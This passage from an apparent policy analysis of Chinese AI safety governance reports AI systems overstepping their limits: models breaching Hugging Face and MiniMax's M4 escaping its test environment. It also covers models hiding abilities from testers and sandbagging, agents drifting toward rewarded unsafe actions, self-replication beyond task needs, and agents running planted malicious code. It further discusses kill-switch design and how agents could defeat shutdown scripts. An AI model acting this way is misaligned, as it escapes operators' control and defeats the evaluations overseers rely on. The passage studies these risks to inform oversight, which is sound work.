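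Zhong's argument for a connection comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Suppose a very capable AI has the single goal of making paperclips. It would take ever more material, land and energy, and remove whatever stood in its way, without any malice. The models that broke into Hugging Face seem to have behaved like this on a small scale. They were trying to get a better test result, worked out that the site might hold material about the test, and treated the barrier around them as another obstacle to get past. If agents become more capable and still behave this way, they will be able to get past better barriers.

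Zhong also reports the opposing view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Shao Pengming of Shenzhen Technology University, whom Cao interviewed, makes a more specific objection. Shao thinks the incidents show that agents can now carry out long chains of actions by themselves, rather than that AI is suddenly going out of control. In Shao's view, network isolation, permissions and testing have not kept up with this ability, which implies that the answer is better engineering.

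The July case fits Shao's description better than Qing's. The models entered systems without authorisation, but the defenders blocked the attack, and people could then investigate it. Nothing in the Chinese accounts suggests that the models gained lasting power or survived an attempt to switch them off. The case is still evidence against the claim that AI will only ever do what its operators ask. Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University of China, takes a position between Shao's and Qing's, saying in the Qingzhou programme that AI is still within human control but that keeping it there depends on preventing risks that have not yet appeared.

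Zhong also argues that the United States pays too little attention to safety because it leaves AI to the market, and that the July incident was one result. This is hard to reconcile with the paperclip argument in the same commentary. If an agent oversteps because it pursues one goal too single-mindedly, a Chinese agent with a similar goal and the same tools could do it too. American policy can't explain why the models looked for a way out, though it may explain why a company tested them carelessly.

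Loss of control over AI is separate from the Party-state's loss of control, because an AI can do exactly what its user wants and still trouble the Party. The China Media Project often found it easy to get Chinese chatbots to produce content that Beijing would consider politically harmful, though the chatbots were still under human control. TC260 warned in version 1.0 that social media bots could gain "discourse power and agenda-setting power", and that officials might leak secrets by typing them into an AI service. In both cases the state loses control of information, but the committee does not call either of them loss of control.

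A sceptic might suspect that "human control" is a euphemism for Party control. Wang's commentary gives this some support by putting social stability beside the survival of humanity, and so does the word "controllable". Xinhua's *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* reported that Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". But in Chinese technology policy the word often means that supply does not depend on foreigners, and a Chinese-made system could be controllable in that sense and still fail to stop when ordered to. Yang's call for "independent and controllable" AI, for example, is about China's dependence on foreign training chips and on software frameworks led by foreign companies.

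The sceptic's reading does not fit the passages on agents well, because a model that hides its abilities from a tester is a problem for a company in any country, whatever its government thinks about free speech. The opening statement of principles also focuses less on the state than it once did. Version 1.0 included the protection of national sovereignty. In version 3.0, TC260 leaves that out of the corresponding paragraph and proposes research into common rules for catastrophic AI risks, although it mentions national security shortly afterwards. The Party-state's worry is real and older than the others, but it does not explain most of what TC260 has written about loss of control since 2025.

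Some remedies would also serve the state. If every agent had a traceable identity, a company could find out which agent had deleted its files, and the police could find out who was running it.

### What the remedies can and cannot stop

The Qingzhou programme summarises Version 3.0's three main measures for agents, all meant to prevent overstepping. A person must approve high-risk actions at key points, each agent should have a unique identity with credentials to prove it, and an agent should get only the permissions its task requires. For example, an agent that books business trips needs calendar access and a spending limit, but not access to personnel files.

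Limiting permissions is the most direct of the three because it reduces the damage an agent can do even if nobody notices what it is doing. However, it works only as well as the software that enforces it. The OpenAI models had no permission to access the internet directly, but they reached it by exploiting a security flaw.

Human approval has a different weakness, which is that designers have to know in advance which decisions are important. Zhong observes that an agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations in a way its designers never imagined, so each step may look harmless to the person approving it. Asking for approval more often does not solve this, since an employee who sees two hundred requests a day will soon stop reading them. Approval is better suited to a few actions that are easy to recognise and hard to undo, such as paying out a large sum or deleting a database.

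An agent's identity mostly helps after an incident, when investigators can use it to see which agents took part. Zeng expects it to help prevent incidents too, but that benefit is less clear.

Zeng would add independent testing, because companies do not know about every new risk and cannot be left to regulate themselves. Testing assumes that a model behaves the same way in the test as it will in use. If a model recognises the test and conceals what it can do, a good result is weak evidence that it is safe. TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 that such behaviour raises new problems for controlling a system, interrupting it and relying on safety evaluations.

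The texts offer much less guidance on an AI that might escape human control. Value alignment is the right aim, but a committee cannot achieve it by requiring it. Zeng thinks poor alignment caused the July incident. In Zeng's view, models learn from the internet the unscrupulous ways people sometimes solve problems, and nobody has effectively taught them that these are unacceptable. Qing proposes using AI to monitor risks, run safety tests and respond to emergencies. That would speed up detection, but people would also need to know that the monitoring AI was reliable.

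An off switch for an AI agent works like a household circuit breaker, which cuts the power when the current passes a safe limit. A bank whose agent checks accounts overnight, for example, would need to record what the agent does in a log the agent cannot edit. It would also need to decide what should trip the breaker, such as an attempt to contact an unfamiliar server. When that happens, a separate system has to withdraw the agent's passwords, close its network connections and end its processes. It also has to stop any other agents the agent has started and any jobs it has scheduled for later.

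The separation is essential because a shutdown script offers no protection if the agent can edit it, as the cases in version 3.0 show. An agent can copy a file or attack a server in seconds, so a "one-click" button is of little use if the person who should press it is asleep. For the fastest failures, the breaker has to trip automatically.

Stopping an agent can also cause harm. If the bank's agent has recorded money leaving one account but not yet arriving in another, an abrupt halt leaves the books wrong. If an agent is running a furnace or a convoy of vehicles, cutting the power may be the most dangerous choice. The operator therefore has to plan a safe state for the system to fall back to, and practise reaching it. Such preparation is routine in aviation and nuclear power, but the details are specific to each installation, so a general framework can only require companies to do it, without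 specifying how.

All of this depends on the operator controlling the computer, the passwords and the network. When someone downloads an open-weight model, the developer controls none of them, so it cannot withdraw a password or cut a connection, and it usually does not know that the copy is running. A developer could include an off switch in the software that comes with the weights, but the user can delete it or use other software. A switch that needs a signal from the developer fails once the user disconnects the machine from the internet.

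Other people may still be able to stop such a copy. The owner can build a circuit breaker, a cloud company can shut down a machine it rents out, and the victim of an attack can block the connection. But each can act only on what they control, and the owner may be the one who wants the attack to continue. CAC can order a company in Beijing to switch off its chatbot, but if the company has also published the weights, the order will not stop a copy running on a private computer in another country.

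## What have tests of Chinese models found?

Tests show that Chinese models can help carry out cyberattacks, and that agents built on them easily learn unsafe behavior. The evidence that one of these models would escape human control is much weaker. Most of the published figures come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit institute that tests Chinese and American models side by side.

### Red lines and yellow lines

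In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers to adopt voluntarily. The Shanghai framework is separate from TC260's document and much narrower, covering only severe risks from the most advanced general-purpose models. In it, a red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is getting close to one.

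Zhang and colleagues explain that a developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protections and oversight before going further. If the model crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict its development or keep it from the public. One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework pairs this red line with two sets of test questions, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, which measure a model's knowledge of hazardous biology and its skill at laboratory work.

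The laboratory and Concordia AI have since produced a second version. It sets red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026). Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adopts the same lines for open-weight models, with a wider margin of safety.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), its first technical report, placed each model in a green, yellow or red zone for seven kinds of risk. The ratings were based on where a model would run, who or what might cause harm with it, and what it was able to do. No model reached a red zone, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. For deception and self-replication, most models were in the green zone, but some reasoning models, which work through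 a problem step by step before answering, were in the yellow zone.

In version 1.5 of their technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) cover eight Chinese and five American models available by 31 January 2026. They conclude that current risks are "manageable" but need closer monitoring. Ten of the models took all the tests in the table below, in which they attacked simulated computer networks, tried to change another AI's vote, and worked as agents that searched for software online and found programs containing malicious code.

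| Model | Country and release | Cyberattack score (0 to 1) | AI votes changed | Used malicious code | Used it after a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US, closed | 0.335 | 77.4% | 86.2% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | US, closed | 0.280 | 65.3% | 83.7% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-max | China, closed | 0.190 | 87.5% | 94.1% | 64.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | China, closed | 0.170 | 94.4% | 88.4% | 83.0% |
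| GLM-4.7 | China, open-weight | 0.166 | 83.6% | 93.3% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | US, closed | 0.161 | 92.7% | 95.0% | 2.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | China, open-weight | 0.153 | 68.0% | 82.1% | 65.5% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | China, open-weight | 0.075 | 91.7% | 89.0% | 89.2% |
| Kimi K2 | China, open-weight | 0.063 | 71.4% | 88.2% | 86.8% |
| Grok 4 | US, closed | 0.012 | 79.2% | 94.4% | 70.0% |

### Tests that bear on misuse

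The cyberattack score comes from PACEbench, a set of 32 tasks with simulated targets. In 17 of them, the model attacks a single machine with one known security flaw. Seven involve several machines, and most of these tasks include safe machines, so the model has to find which ones it can attack. In another five, it must break into one machine to reach the next, and the last three put a firewall in front of the target. The model gets five attempts at each task, and the harder groups with several machines count for more of the score.

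Qwen3-max, the best Chinese model, scored a little over half as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GLM-4.7, the best open-weight model, scored about half. Every model failed the most complex task, which required breaking into one network and then using it to enter a second. A few got into the first machine and then lost track of the larger goal. The models also wasted time trying to break into safe machines that had no flaw to exploit.

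The firewall results contain a mistake. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past a firewall, but their table of scores shows one success out of three for each of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1. The total scores include these successes. Without them, MiniMax-M2.1 would drop from 0.153 to about 0.09, and the two leading American models would still be ahead of Qwen3-max, but by less.

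From these results Liu and colleagues judged the threat of advanced autonomous cyberattacks to be low for now, but that judgement was out of date by the end of the year. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reported on 8 December that MiniMax's tests had shown its new open-weight model M4 could combine several flaws to break out of its test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure. M4 also broke modern encryption schemes that nobody had publicly broken before. In response, MiniMax strengthened its own defences and restricted some of the model's abilities in the public version.

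In the Shanghai laboratory's earlier tests, models quickly solved hacking puzzles of low and medium difficulty but failed the long ones, and they rarely recovered when a first attempt went wrong. A criminal with some experience could still give such a model the easier steps and correct its mistakes. The low scores on long attacks are therefore less reassuring about criminal use than about models acting alone.

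Open models are probably less than a year behind closed ones, according to a November 2025 estimate in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The difference in ability can still be large, because performance in some areas is doubling every eight months, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If both estimates hold, defenders have less than a year to prepare before anyone can download a model with abilities similar to those of today's best closed models.

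China's best-known government-linked test also concerns cyberattacks. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, examined fifteen code-generating models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, was the "success rate for non-professionals in generating complete attack code". "High risk" therefore meant, at least in part, that a person without training could often get the model to write a working attack. This is a rating of misuse risk and is not equivalent to crossing a red line in the Shanghai risk framework. Fifteen models from three developers are too few to show how common the problem is across the industry.

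In the manipulation tests, all ten models changed the other AI's vote more than half the time. The results are a poor guide to which model is most persuasive, because the rankings differed between tasks. Doubao Seed 1.8 was the best at changing votes but had the lowest success rate at reversing another AI's attitude on an issue, about 82 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest, nearly 99 per cent.

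The new tests also used AI models as the audience. Liu and colleagues think models are easy to persuade because developers train them to please users, so the same arguments may work less well on people. In the laboratory's 2025 experiment, human participants discussed nine controversial topics with the models, and more capable models were generally more persuasive. Liu and colleagues also trained two small Qwen models to resist persuasion, which reduced their average change of opinion by 62 and 49 per cent.

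In 2025 the laboratory tested whether models could find mistakes in biological laboratory procedures, how much they knew about hazardous biology and chemistry, and whether they refused inappropriate requests for that knowledge. No model crossed a red line. Version 1.5 did not repeat these tests, so the result does not apply to models released after them.

Even a new round of questions would leave much unknown about how far a model helps people do dangerous tasks. Studies of "human uplift" measure this by comparing how well people do a task with and without a model, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they lack such studies in some areas. A model that answers hard questions about viruses may be of little use to a beginner who cannot keep cells alive in a laboratory, while a model that does badly on the questions may still help an expert who is stuck on one step.

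### Tests that bear on loss of control

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) treats loss of control as happening only when a model simultaneously has a motive its developers did not intend, is capable of causing harm and evades monitoring. Cyber tests measure only the capability. To show that a model might escape control, a test would also have to show that it has an unintended motive. The 13 frontier models in the study received moderate risk scores, with clear differences between them.

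The malicious-code test comes closer, because the agent does something its user never asked for. Liu and colleagues gave each agent 371 tasks in which it searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found a program that someone had tampered with. The agents used the bad code in 82 to 95 per cent of cases. When the researchers added a reminder to treat downloaded code as potentially unsafe, the rate fell to about 3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. None of the Chinese models fell below 60 per cent, and Seed-OSS-36B did not improve.

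This is a serious weakness for anyone who runs an agent on one of these models, but the harmful intention comes from the person who planted the code, not from the model. The problem is not limited to Chinese models, since the American model Grok 4 still used the bad code 70 per cent of the time after the reminder. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified which responses were unsafe, so the exact percentages depend on its classifications.

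In another experiment, which involved no attacker, Liu and colleagues gave agents records of earlier tasks, including which actions had earned good feedback, and then a new request. Many agents repeated the kinds of actions that had earned good feedback even when they were unsafe. For example, a customer service agent might offer an unauthorised refund because refunds had pleased customers before. GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses in customer service rose from zero to 100 per cent. Qwen3-max gave unsafe responses every time in both sales and customer service, even after a warning. With the warning, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any of the four fields tested, which also included medicine and finance.

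These agents developed a goal their owners had not given them, from ordinary feedback and without any change to their weights. They did not seek power or try to avoid shutdown, but their drift is the clearest evidence in the Shanghai tests for the mild kind of loss of control.

Drift can also begin in training. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned four open-weight models, three of them Chinese, on examples that contained mistakes in mathematics, programming or medicine. The models became more dishonest and deceptive on unrelated subjects, even when only 1 to 5 per cent of the training data was flawed. Small, plausible mistakes sometimes did as much damage as severe ones. The laboratory had also found in 2025 that models can deliberately underperform in tests when prompted to, and that stronger models do this more readily.

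A company could cause this problem by accident if it fine-tuned a downloaded model on data it hadn't checked carefully. Yet Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases it. They count safeguards damaged by innocent fine-tuning as an accident risk. The Shanghai experiment did not compare open models with closed ones that customers had fine-tuned through the developer's own service, so it doesn't prove them wrong. But it suggests that accidents are hard to separate from the beginnings of loss of control, because a model that has become deceptive by accident is also harder to supervise.

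One experiment had a more encouraging result. Agents spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite the file containing their own core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four Chinese models and subjected them to 30 attacks from web pages with hidden commands. The attacks worked less often than before, with the success rate falling from 23 to 13 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 53 to 33 per cent for Qwen3-32B.

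For the other two models, though, the improvement was a single attack out of 30. Liu and colleagues point out that the agents had also been reading a forum where people had steered much of the discussion towards security. Agents that rewrote their instructions after reading something else might have become less safe.

The self-replication experiment sounds the most alarming. An agent ran an online service on a group of computers while an automatic process kept shutting down its copies. Liu and colleagues recorded whether the agent noticed, whether it started more copies, and whether it set up a separate service that the process could not reach. DeepSeek-V3 started copies in 90 per cent of its runs and set up a separate service in half of them. DeepSeek-R1 never set up a separate service, and only one version of Qwen did, in 10 per cent of its runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an American model, did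 so most often, in 70 per cent of its runs.

But the agent's main task was to keep the service available and to take appropriate measures if copies disappeared. An agent that made more copies was mostly following its instructions, and the new copies stayed within the same group of computers. The experiment therefore shows that some models can copy themselves when a task calls for it, but it is little evidence of whether they would do so against their owners' wishes. It is more worrying that some models tried to make more copies than the task needed. DeepSeek-V3 tried to go beyond three copies in 80 per cent of its runs, when one working service elsewhere would have been enough.

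All 21 model versions in this experiment were also older than those in the table above. The experiment used a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, and Chinese developers have since released much stronger agents. Nobody can infer from these figures how often M4 or GLM-5.3 would replicate, or whether either would do so more sensibly.

Concordia AI follows newer models more regularly through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers 15 leading developers worldwide and looks at cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* calls it the first platform in China devoted to catastrophic risks. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the platform's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that protection against misuse was improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August the platform's risk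 indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. The platform also covers foreign developers, so these trends describe the industry as a whole.

### Who can test models in China?

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tests for severe risks that researchers at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, including Zeng Yi, worked on with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Chinese authorities also began building a state-led safety benchmark for AI models in July 2026, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). It covers risks such as data leaks and false outputs, so it may add little to what is known about loss of control.

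The China AI Safety and Development Association is more like a research network, as its Chinese name indicates, than a counterpart to the UK AI Security Institute, as foreign observers sometimes treat it. In July 2025 it hosted a session on development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. There CAICT, a member of the network, joined Tsinghua University, the Shanghai laboratory and other institutes to present CAICT's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), a set of voluntary promises by companies. CAICT said it would work with the companies on disclosure and on testing whether they keep their promises.

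The British institute is a single government body. Its own testers have evaluated advanced models since November 2023 in areas critical to national security and public safety. The Chinese association is made up of institutes that each have their own staff, funders and methods. If two of them disagreed about whether a model was dangerous, membership in the association would not by itself give anyone the authority to settle the question.

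The comparison is less one-sided on legal power. Britain set up its institute to do research and advise the government, not to regulate. In China, CAC can keep an unregistered public chatbot off the market. But as Zhang and colleagues observe, China's current rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophic risks. CAC can therefore require a test, while most people who know how to test for loss of control work elsewhere and depend on developers' cooperation.

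### Is Chinese testing behind?

Poor disclosure is too common among AI developers to show a lag peculiar to China, although critics can point to Chinese examples. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence, but Zhang and colleagues note that it did not publish the results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the European company Mistral. The index grades companies' safety practices, not how dangerous their models are.

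Chinese institutions now test for catastrophic risks, so the older criticism that they hardly do so is out of date. The Shanghai laboratory has published two rounds of detailed results that include American models, Concordia AI reports regularly on 15 developers, and the Beijing institute has its own benchmark. The researchers also openly acknowledge the limits of their tests. Liu and colleagues, for example, warn that they may not have tried as hard as a determined attacker would to bring out a model's most dangerous abilities, so their scores may understate the real risks.

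Chinese testing is weaker in its timing. The Shanghai laboratory tested models that were already available, so its findings came too late to affect their release. The delay matters most for open-weight models, because the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. MiniMax's tests of M4 were more useful in this respect because the company acted on the results before it published the model.

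The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report that Zeng co-led, recommends testing for dangerous abilities before deployment whenever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It found most of the 24 countries it assessed better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation and verification. It also describes the conditions that might trigger a catastrophe as poorly understood. This makes it hard for testers in any country to know whether they are looking for the right signs.

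## Why does Beijing encourage open-weight models while warning of their abuse?

Beijing encourages open-weight models mainly because they help Chinese companies cope with a shortage of computing power and spread Chinese technology abroad. Officials know criminals can abuse these models but have mostly accepted that risk so far.

### What TC260 says can go wrong

TC260 first set out the dangers in version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights. The committee was concerned that a defect in a base model would spread to everything built on it. Suppose a developer publishes a model that tends to write insecure code. A hospital adapts it for its records system, and a software firm turns it into a coding assistant. Both products inherit the weakness, possibly without either organisation knowing.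 TC260 also warned that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models".

Its only technical remedy was to better assess how flaws spread from base and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying. An assessment would help a hospital that wants to know about a flaw, but a criminal will not submit a malicious model for testing.

In version 3.0, TC260 added the problems that safeguards can be removed and that copies of a model cannot be repaired. Its list of model risks also includes attackers who alter the weights directly or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. But the committee does not consider closed models the safe alternative. It objects that they are difficult to audit, that their makers design the safeguards alone, and that customers cannot adjust those safeguards to their own needs.

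Version 3.0 also covers people who share and use open models. TC260 wants tighter security management of the open-source ecosystem and its supply chains, and lists prohibited acts for anyone who downloads and uses an open model, according to a state television interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen Yuheng, the guest, described the general approach as a moving balance, with safety measures that get stricter as the risk rises. The framework is not binding, so the list will not deter a criminal, but a company could copy it into its licence terms or staff rules.

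In the broadcast that CNR republished, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, said China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Wang was speaking a year after TC260 had chosen assessment as its response to open-weight risk.

CAC puts more direct pressure on the websites where developers share models. Its "clear and bright" enforcement campaigns began by cleaning up online content and now also cover open-source communities. chinapolicy reports that CAC can penalise hosts that fail to verify users' identities, keep emergency procedures or promptly remove problem models and datasets. This gives the regulator some power over copies hosted in China. However, ModelScope, the main Chinese site for sharing models, holds about 170,000, while the American site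 Hugging Face holds more than two million.

Chinese scholars describe similar dangers. Gu Lingyun of Peking University worried at a May 2026 round table, held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, that nobody can recall published weights, or track them once people have modified and shared them. Tsinghua University's *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), a collection of papers on the abuse of AI by terrorists and criminal groups, says the most advanced models could amplify such threats because they change how people acquire specialist knowledge.

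### What Beijing gains from open weights

Gu also called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty", which is closer to how officials usually discuss them. According to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), government support contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models, though it was not the only cause and may not last. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) gives the fullest account of Beijing's motives and also reports Gu's remarks.

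Cheung and Wang start with computing power. In 2025 America's four biggest technology firms invested at least $350 billion in AI, while their Chinese equivalents invested less than $40 billion. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. Cheung and Wang took his remarks from a copy on GitHub, so his exact figures deserve some caution.

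Open release eases the chip shortage but does not end it. When a company runs a model for its customers, their queries occupy chips that the company could have used to train its next model. Customers who download the weights supply their own chips, and some improve the model and publish the result, which gives the company free research. But the company still needs large clusters of chips for training, and a customer abroad can keep an improvement to itself if the licence allows.

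Open weights also create a market for Chinese chips. Nvidia's lead depends partly on CUDA, the software through which programmers use its chips, because customers who have built their systems on CUDA find it hard to switch. If a developer publishes a model's weights, a company such as Huawei can adapt its chips and software to that model directly. Liang said that Chinese products were quickly eroding Nvidia's advantage, but that matching one Nvidia chip takes four of Huawei's and that production is limited. Chinese developers also still depend heavily on American software. According to chinapolicy, the American frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow together account for about 64 per cent of their usage, and the leading Chinese frameworks, from Baidu and Huawei, for about 11 per cent each.

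The motive officials discuss most openly is influence in developing countries. At a conference in July 2026, Ke Jixin, a vice-minister at MIIT, promised that China would provide the world with open-source, high-performance models, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). The industry bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026) reported that the NDRC's plan for international cooperation, published at the same conference, includes "open-source ecosystem sharing" among its eight actions.

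Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones for the first time in 2025. Alibaba's Qwen is the largest family of models on Hugging Face, where developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of it, and Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen. These figures are a poor measure of how much people use the models, since a download may lead to a national service or only to a short experiment.

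Zhang Huibin, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to "naturally accept" the standards and governance norms that come with them. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules". Some American writers expect something similar but regard it as a trap. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's approach to Huawei's telecoms business, arguing that China gives the weights away, sells the products around them and profits from the resulting dependence.

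The comparison is only partly right. A government that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Beijing does, but it can't do the same with a phone network that needs the manufacturer's parts and engineers. Any lasting dependence would have to come from Chinese cloud services, chips or future versions of the model. Adopting the model would not necessarily mean adopting the rules either, because a foreign user can fine-tune it to follow different ones.

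Companies have their own commercial reasons for releasing open-weight models. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said that the company's main model was closed in 2024, but that its leaders changed their minds after DeepSeek published its R1 model. They saw that a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money from its API, which lets customers use the model on the developer's servers. Li added that Zhipu could not enter the American market with a closed model because "people just don't accept your API".

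American law has helped by leaving published weights uncontrolled. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights, and it withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang conclude that the United States had no legal tool for controlling weights. By July 2026, however, people in Washington were discussing bans on open-weight models from particular countries. Trivium China, a research firm, sees pressure from both governments, as Beijing moves to limit the spread of Chinese models abroad and Washington moves to limit their entry into the United States.

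The last motive is security. A ministry that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the system and may lose access at any time. Zhang and a co-author, Xu Lei, argue that a Chinese closed model solves the first two problems but leaves the ministry dependent on the supplier. Government offices, banks and the armed forces can run an open-weight model on machines without an internet connection and fine-tune it on classified data. Cheung and Wang therefore see no real conflict between open weights and Beijing's idea of security, which includes sovereignty and economic development.

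This is a good argument for having the weights but a weaker one for publishing them. A developer could supply them under contract to an army or a bank and to nobody else. Publication does save small banks and local governments from having to negotiate contracts, and it lets many outsiders look for faults. But the army's needs alone don't require Beijing to let foreign criminals download the same model. The case for releasing weights to everyone depends mostly on the economic and diplomatic gains.

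### Xi's speech and the release of Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, most of which are weights. According to The Wire China, within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding (building the parts of a website that users see). CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua University, calls it the largest open-weight model so far. Moonshot put the weights online on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule.

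The day after the announcement, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai and told the audience to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". To many, this sounded like an endorsement of open weights regardless of the risk, because it came so soon after Kimi K3.

The full speech is less clear-cut. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) makes four observations. He calls for open source in the first, which is on innovation and growth. In the second, he asks countries to keep AI "secure and controllable", using laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control. The third covers respect for different cultures, and the fourth covers cooperation through the United Nations and help for poorer countries. Near the end, he calls for constant improvement of measures against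 loss of control, but he never explains what should happen when a model is both worth sharing and dangerous.

Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, therefore regards the speech as evidence that Beijing has not yet decided. His *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares the first two observations with a formula Xi used in 2014, in which development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition of development. The government accepts that development and security can conflict and insists on having both.

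Webster also notes that the phrase "open source and openness" goes back to China's 2017 AI plan, before large language models existed. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* argues that because Chinese state media use "open source" for chip designs as well as models, Beijing could later restrict models without formally abandoning Xi's promise.

Webster's interpretation is more convincing than the idea that Xi settled the matter, because officials on both sides can quote the speech. When TC260 wrote the preface to version 3.0 two months later, it borrowed whole phrases from Xi. It used the title of his second observation, on awareness of risk and controllability, as its guiding principle. Neither the preface nor the five principles mention open source, which is natural in a safety document. An MIIT official writing about industrial growth could just as easily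 begin with the first observation.

Other specialists also noticed Xi's emphasis on safety. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls Xi's remarks his first known mention of loss of control as a danger specific to AI, but doubts that they show concern about models whose goals differ from what their makers intended. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks Xi is not ready to give up open source, because cheap Chinese models offer a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. She still expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what developers can publish.

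Beijing could have blocked Moonshot's release in the eleven days between the announcement and the upload. Webster infers that officials did not see the release as an unacceptable risk, and suggests several reasons. They probably don't expect dissidents to threaten the Party with a downloaded model, since anyone trying to reach a large audience would still have to use Chinese platforms that check identities and monitor users. Chinese computer systems were already vulnerable to foreign hackers, so a new model alters a danger that already exists. Officials may also expect American companies, with their more advanced models, to run into new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to block the next Chinese release.

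The last of these is the least comforting, because an accident in America might persuade Beijing to hold back a future model but would come too late for weights that people had already downloaded. China also cannot rely on always being behind America. M4, an open-weight model from the Chinese company MiniMax, produced new attacks on encryption.

Beijing allowed the release of Kimi K3, a model with weak safeguards and, by American standards, moderate hacking ability. Webster cites an American and British government analysis which found that recent Chinese models were well behind the best American ones at hacking, and that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. But Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher quoted by Shen (2026), thinks that as open-weight models approach the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, China may decide, as the United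 States did, that they are too dangerous to release. Webster adds that a disaster traced to a Chinese model could damage the country's reputation, much as the Covid pandemic did.

### Can attackers afford to run the largest models?

A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the biggest models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run them on a scale that would threaten China's national security. The one country that has enough, the United States, already has better models, the engineer said.

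The hardware is so expensive that few criminal gangs would buy it. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up two bytes, the file is 5.6 terabytes, and a computer has to hold nearly all of it in fast memory to answer questions at a useful speed. The file alone would fill 70 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Webster estimates that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity.

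An attacker who doesn't own the machines needed to run an open-weight model can rent them by the hour from a cloud company, or pay per question to use a model that another business runs. Renting restores some control, because the host can watch for abuse and close the account, but the attacker only needs to find one host that doesn't check.

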